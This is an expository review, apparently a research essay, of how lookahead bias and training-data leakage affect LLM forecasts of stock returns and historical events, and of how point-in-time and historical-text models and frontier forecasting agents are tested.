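Suppose that each headline has a true tone with variance 1, and the return rises one-for-one with it. Two models read the headline, and each makes its own independent error, also with variance 1. Neither knows the future. Each score then has a variance of 2, and its covariance with the other score and with the return is 1. The best weights solve

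$$2w_f+w_b=1,\qquad w_f+2w_b=1$$

so each score gets a weight of 1/3. The premium test would report β₂ = 1/3 without any leak, and with 61,290 headlines that could easily be highly significant.

Yan and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, but their published coefficients suggest that the example is close to their data. Dividing each effect per standard deviation by its coefficient gives the score's standard deviation, which is 0.64 for the real-time DatedGPT series, 0.53 for the 2024 vintage and 0.56 for the difference between them. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.56 between the two models' scores, compared with 0.5 in the example, so the models evidently disagree about many headlines.

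The same figures allow a rough estimate of the premium without any advantage for the later model. If DatedGPT-2024 had predicted returns only as well as the real-time series, with an effect of 28.3 instead of 33.0, the test would still have given a premium of about 19 basis points. For PIT-4B, the premium would have been about 33 basis points. The same calculation reproduces the reported premiums of 26.4 and 40.1 to within 1.5 basis points. Most of each premium could therefore come from combining two imperfect readings. The rest reflects the later vintage's better performance, which could be due to a leak or to better reading.

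Kelly and colleagues found the same effect in the opposite direction. Their tuned real-time portfolio earned 11.3% a year beyond what the tuned final vintage could account for. Lookahead bias cannot explain this extra return, because the real-time series was trained on less text from the future than the final vintage.

Yan and colleagues respond to the concern that later vintages might have better training data. They note that PIT's real-time performance was stable after 2014, and that they trained each DatedGPT vintage from scratch on about the same amount of text. This makes it less likely that the later models are much better at interpreting text. It does not fix the problem with the test, because a second model that is only as good as the first also gets a positive weight.

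Yan and colleagues could settle the matter with a placebo test using models they already have, but they report no such test. For headlines from 2020, they could use DatedGPT-2019 as the real-time model and DatedGPT-2018 in place of the later one. Both models' training data end before the forecast date, so knowledge of the future could not explain any premium. A premium of about 19 basis points would mean that most of the reported 26.4 is an artifact, while a premium close to zero would mean that most of it is real.

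Other evidence also suggests that models this small remember too little to produce a large premium. The regression adjusts for each company's average return, so a model would need some idea of when a company's shares rose or fell, not just that the company did well over the decade. In the tests by Qian and colleagues, point-in-time models of about this size recalled dated facts no better than chance. DatedGPT-2024 scored only 0.44 on the GDP question from Arunkumar and colleagues, though its training text covered almost every quarter. A vaguer memory, such as how a company's scandal ended, might still affect a model's judgment of a headline.

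*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, which Yan coauthored, describes a test that avoids the second-reader problem by comparing a model with itself. The test checks whether the model's forecasts are more accurate when it can recall the outcome from the company and date alone. One weakness is that recall is strongest for crisis years, when returns may be easier or harder to predict for other reasons.

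A placebo test that found no leakage in DatedGPT would not rule it out in larger models. GPT-5 did far better in Qian and colleagues' tests, so it has memorized far more that could leak into a backtest.

### How much predictability survives

He and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the apparent forecasting skill of ordinary models would remain without lookahead bias. Using the same news source as before, they asked the real-time ChronoGPT-Instruct series whether headlines from 2007 to 2023 were favorable, unfavorable or unclear for the stock. They gave the same prompt to three ordinary models:

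| Model | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 1.76 |
| Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat | 1.53 |
| ChronoGPT-Instruct, real-time series | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.38 |

ChronoGPT-Instruct's Sharpe ratio is 62% of Qwen's and 54% of the larger Llama's. ChronoGPT-Instruct is smaller than both models and had much less training, so part of the gap must come from its weaker ability. He et al. therefore call these percentages a conservative lower bound on the share of predictability that would remain without leakage.

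The argument depends on the assumption that more parameters and more training text make a model better at this task, so that a leak-free version of Qwen or Llama would do at least as well as ChronoGPT-Instruct. The smaller Llama is a counterexample. It was trained on far more text than ChronoGPT-Instruct, including text from after the forecast dates, yet it scored only 0.38. By the same arithmetic, 250% of its predictability would remain without the leak. It has fewer parameters than ChronoGPT-Instruct, but its score shows that how a model responds to a particular prompt can matter more than its training or its knowledge of the future.

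The bound also changes a lot with the set-up. Yan and colleagues' backtest used different headlines and slightly different wording. In it, the smaller Llama had a Sharpe ratio of 3.60 and the larger one had 3.75, while the real-time ChronoGPT-Instruct series had 0.59. That would put the surviving share at 16%, compared with 54% in He and colleagues' test. Both could be valid lower bounds, but a bound that varies this much mostly reflects how well ChronoGPT-Instruct handles the prompt.

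Comparing models within one family is more useful. The tuned real-time DatedGPT series achieved 88% of the Sharpe ratio of its 2024 vintage, though this result comes from one set of headlines and models with 1.3 billion parameters.

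## What the models show about AI's ability to forecast events

Predicting the next day's stock returns is a narrow test of forecasting. *Vintage Large Language Models*, a talk by Owain Evans that treats the models of 2024 as current, proposed a much broader one. Developers would train a model on text up to 2019, add the search tools and prompting methods that turn a language model into a forecaster, and score it on events up to 2024. Evans was most interested in the first year of the pandemic. The model could read the evidence as it accumulated and forecast the next six months, a period that human forecasters often got wrong, though it could hardly be expected to predict the outbreak itself.

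Evans also wanted to use these models to train AI to forecast. This training requires examples of good forecasts, and people find it hard to judge a forecast before the outcome is known. For millions of past events, the outcome is already known. The same approach could test whether a model can invent things, such as whether one trained on text up to 1989 could come up with the web or quantum computing.

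The obstacles Evans named are a shortage of text, the cost of training, and leakage of later information into the training data. A strong model might need 50 trillion words and cost more than $200 million to train. Some leakage is unavoidable, because what people preserve from the past depends on what they later care about. Evans suggested saving money by training a model up to one date and then continuing along separate branches, much as the developers of ChronoGPT built each vintage from the previous one. A weak model trained only on old documents could also paraphrase them to produce more training data for a stronger one.

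He was fairly optimistic about text, since scientific papers, statistics and encyclopedias survive from earlier periods and the missing text is mostly casual writing. But the shortage is severe. The largest attempt described below used 260 billion tokens, about 0.5% of Evans's figure, and paraphrasing the originals cannot add facts they lack.

### Models from 1930 and 1913

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, presented a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. As a first look at its foresight, they took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature and measured how surprising the model found each one:

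$$\text{surprise}=\frac{-\sum_{t}\log_2 p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{\text{length of the text in bytes}}$$

Average surprise per byte is closely related to perplexity, but it allows a fair comparison between models that split text into different tokens. It rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Changes in vocabulary and topic would also produce this curve, so it does not by itself show that foresight fades with distance. A description of the Sputnik launch contains a name that no English reader knew in 1930, so it would score as surprising even if the model rated space travel as likely. A forecast also has to favour one outcome over another, and the surprise score for a single description does not measure that. A better test would compare the scores for "Germany invades Poland" and "Poland invades Germany". Both use the same words, all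 familiar in 1930, so a difference in surprise would have to come from which event the model rates as more likely.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, ran a similar test on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. Talkie's average surprise was 1.14 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.61 for later ones, a rise of 41%. The surprise of Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, did not rise in this way around 1930, so descriptions of later events are not harder for every model to predict. But Llama's surprise rose by 42% after its cutoff in 2023. That figure comes from only 38 events, and Llama's training data probably included Wikipedia's accounts of the older ones. Still, if surprise measured how hard events are to foresee, one would expect a larger rise for talkie than for Llama, because talkie's later events span 95 years and Llama's span about two.

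Luo and colleagues also included the year of each event in the text they scored. A model whose training text rarely included the number 1957 will assign it a low probability, whatever happened that year.

Another of their experiments shows how much wording alone can affect accuracy. They had a modern model rewrite questions about everyday activities, such as cooking and fishing, in older prose without changing the task. The accuracy of their own 1913 model rose from 36% to 40%, while that of the modern model Qwen3-4B fell from 66% to 54%. Talkie's score barely changed, so modern wording may be less of a problem for it than for the smaller models trained on historical text.

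The idea for the surprise test came from the company Calcifer Computing. *A Model of the Language Process* (Duderstadt and Helm, 2026) describes the company's model, TLM-1, which learned how American English changed between 1990 and 2019 from documents labelled by year. TLM-1 resembles another of Evans's suggestions, a single model trained on everything, with a date on every document. But it started from a modern model, and the labels did not fully control what information it used. When Duderstadt and Helm had it fill in the president's name in a sentence, the result was Obama for every year. Its answers matched the presidents' terms of office only after they corrected for its general bias toward some names. They suggest that extending the year labels past 2019 might forecast future language, but they did not test this.

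### Leaks in the historical-text models

Levine and colleagues report that later text leaked into talkie's training data, although they describe models like it as free of contamination "by construction". An earlier version with 7 billion parameters contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The released model also contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. This could help explain why surprise rose most in the 1950s and 1960s, since leaked text about the 1940s would make that decade look more predictable than it was.

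Old text also has to be transcribed from paper. Conventional scanning software makes so many errors that a model trained on its output achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning of the text raised this to 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts into the old text. Modern knowledge could also have leaked into the chat version of talkie, because the researchers used Claude models to grade its answers and to hold practice conversations with it.

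Luo and colleagues had seen leaks of later text in other models, including one trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". They tried to be stricter with their own model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text ending in 1913. Its tuning answers were based on historical documents and followed the same kind of vocabulary rule as DatedGPT's.

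Some later text still got into TypewriterLM's training data. The model gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia was founded, and an earlier version described the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both answers to library records that date a series by its first volume. For example, the journal of the US House of Representatives began in 1789, so the date filter let through a volume that discussed the civil rights laws.

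To measure leaks more systematically, they asked each model about 1,744 events. A strict pass required the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question, while a relaxed pass required only the detail. The table gives the percentage of events that the tuned models recalled:

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Before cutoff: strict / relaxed | After cutoff: strict / relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
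| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5 / 53.3 | 0.0 / 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 6.2 / 20.3 | 0.1 / 0.6 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 5.6 / 13.5 | 0.0 / 0.2 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 340 million | 0.2 / 1.2 | 0.0 / 0.1 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0.0 / 0.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Weak recall can hide leaks, as it could in the FinDendro tests, so the reassuring results in the last column don't rule them out. Dividing the relaxed rate after the cutoff by the relaxed rate before it gives a rough correction. If the models recall leaked events as easily as legitimate ones, talkie's training data includes text about roughly 2% of later events, and TypewriterLM's about 3%. The true shares could be higher, because a leaked event may appear in only one document and so be harder to recall, or lower, because some relaxed passes may be lucky guesses.

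Leaks on this scale would not ruin a forecasting test, but the models' weakness is a bigger problem. TypewriterLM met the strict standard for only one in sixteen events before its cutoff, which leaves it little information about the past on which to base a forecast.

Historians have also objected to talkie's sources and to its release (Polay, Farr and Jack, 2026, *The Archive is Not a Toy*). According to a summary in Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026), they argue that white, male and elite voices dominate the training text, and that the model presents bigoted outputs as historical truth, without guardrails. The skew also matters for forecasting, because a model trained mostly on what elites printed in English before 1931 would have little information about what the people who later led independence or civil rights movements were thinking.

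They also wrote, on the website Active History, that the talkie announcement claims predictive abilities without the evidence others would need to reproduce the experiment. The complaint is partly right, because the training corpus was not public at the launch. Levine had already said in April that the team would do its best to share the data or at least scripts to recreate it, in a post quoted in Willison (2026), *Introducing talkie*. But anyone can download the model, and Luo and colleagues ran their own version of the surprise test on it. The announcement was also more modest than the criticism suggests. In it, the team described the test as an "early attempt" and promised better ones.

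### A test against a market price

Unlike these tests, *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) asks models for probabilities and compares them with prices on Kalshi, a US prediction market. Traders on Kalshi can buy contracts on whether executives will use a particular word during their company's next earnings call. Each contract pays a dollar if they do, so its price can be read as a probability, with 70 cents meaning roughly a 70% chance. According to the paper, Kalshi settles the contracts by searching the official transcript for the exact word, which leaves little room for dispute about the outcome.

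The usual score for such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. If the true chance of an event is *q*, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

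The first term is zero when the forecast equals the true chance, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. No forecaster can reduce the second term, because it comes from the uncertainty of the event itself.

In *NoLBERT Calls It*, Vatsal (2026) forecast these contracts with a model built on NoLBERT. In *NoLBERT*, Li and Kakhbod had trained that small model only on text from 1976 to 1995 to exclude later knowledge and older usage. Vatsal adapted NoLBERT to earnings calls up to 2023. The resulting forecaster, NoLBERT-Mentions, combines a company's two previous calls with a record of how often the word came up before. On 70,231 contracts from calls in 2025 and 2026, its Brier score was 2.7% better than that of a model that used only the word's history.

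When combined with the Kalshi price a week before the call, it also lowered the Brier score by 2.3% compared with the price alone. A reduction of that size can be meaningful because the part of the score that no one can reduce is usually large. For example, if every word had a 70% chance of being said and the market always put it at 63%, the market's expected score would be 0.2149. A forecaster who always gave the correct 70% would have an expected score of 0.2100, also 2.3% lower.

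Over the following week, the price moved a third of the way towards the model's forecast, which was as far as the outcomes justified. It had completed this move by the hour of the call. The model was therefore useful as a second opinion, but when it disagreed with the market, the market was usually more accurate. Trading on the disagreements earned 5.4 cents per contract after fees (t = 3.7), compared with 0.3 cents for the same rule applied to the price alone. The profit per contract does not show how many contracts a trader could have bought at those prices.

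This is good evidence that a small model with no knowledge of the future can forecast something that market prices don't yet reflect. It is weaker evidence that training on old text helps. Models trained on modern financial and web text did equally well on the 2025–26 calls, and any model whose training ended before those calls could be tested on them fairly.

NoLBERT's original training on old text made a difference in backtests. When Vatsal tested the models on years covered by their training text, this inflated the results of FinBERT-Calls, which is based on a modern financial model, 5.5 times as much as those of NoLBERT-Calls, the version of NoLBERT adapted to the calls. NoLBERT-Calls had also been trained on the calls up to 2023, so its backtests were partly contaminated too. The ratio doesn't show the size of either error, and both could be small. But it does suggest that the text used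 in a model's original training can distort a backtest even when the later adaptation is similar.

Predicting which words will come up on an earnings call is easier in one respect than forecasting a war or an election, because companies tend to repeat themselves. The model did less than 3% better than a forecast based only on the word's past use.

### Testing frontier models

The strongest AI forecasters today are far larger than any of these models. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

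Results from the forecasting platform Metaculus support the same conclusion. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on live questions. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. Individual professionals still took the top four places on the summer leaderboard, so the best people may still forecast better than the bots, even though the team averages were close.

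These are mostly specialised systems built around a language model. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimated in November that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind these systems.

Live questions, which open before anyone knows the answer, are the cleanest way to test such systems, because the outcome can't appear in the search results or the training text. But as with any test that waits for new events, a system that did well in the summer of 2026 might still do badly in a financial crisis, and questions about the distant future take too long to resolve.

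To avoid waiting for events to happen, researchers use past questions and restrict what the model can look up. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) sets each question at a past date and allows only information published before it. One question, dated 1 July 2026, is whether the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. That estimate came out on 13 August, so the test is fair only if neither the model's training text nor its search results contain it.

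A model trained only on text from before its cutoff still fails the second condition if its search tool reveals later information. Suppose researchers gave DatedGPT-2019 a search engine and asked it about 2020. A news page dated January 2020 may include edits made in April or links to newer headlines. The search engine may also rank a page highly because the page later turned out to be important. If a modern language model summarises the results, it can add what it knows about the outcome. These leaks would inflate the model's score just as leaks in its training text would. If its true accuracy were 60% and the search revealed the answers to 10% of the questions, it would score 64%.

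Date limits can greatly change results. In the Agentic Time Machine tests, Kimi-K2.5, an open Chinese model, scored 60.6 without them and 27.1 with them. Some of that drop may come from losing legitimate sources, because a strict filter also removes old pages whose dates it cannot confirm. An overly strict filter therefore makes a model seem less skilled than it is, while an overly loose one has the opposite effect.

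Market prices cause a different problem, although a price from before the forecast date is not a leak, since any forecaster could have looked it up at the time. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) found that when models could see the price, they converged on it without reliably beating it. This held for every model, from an untrained one with 35 billion parameters to Claude Opus 4.5. The study therefore hid the price and gave every model the same tools, search limits and leak filters. The shared setup makes the comparison fairer, because all the models have access to any leak in the search tool. But leaks could still make all their scores too high, and a model that searches more skilfully might find more of the leaked answers.

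Hindsight can also affect the choice of questions. If someone writing questions in 2026 asks about an obscure bank in early 2023, a forecaster could guess from the question alone that something happened to the bank. Training cutoffs and search filters don't remove that clue. Live questions avoid this problem because their authors don't know the outcome.

Point-in-time training could solve the memory problem for frontier models, but it would be unreasonably expensive. At Evans's figure of $200 million per model, training twelve models with yearly cutoffs from scratch would cost $2.4 billion, and he expected the next generation to cost more. Branching the models from a shared training run would cost less. More spending would not supply the text missing for early cutoffs.

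Researchers therefore have to draw conclusions about large models from small ones, which is safer when the small model succeeds than when it fails. If a small clean model forecasts an event well, the necessary information was available at the time, and a stronger clean model could probably have used it too. A failure may mean that the event was unpredictable or that the model was too weak. Most of the historical-text models are so weak that their failures are almost no evidence about frontier models.

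A series of clean models of increasing size might narrow the gap, and Levine and colleagues plan to measure how forecasting improves with scale. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original 2022 ChatGPT. Any estimate for 2026 models would have to extend the trend well beyond that point.
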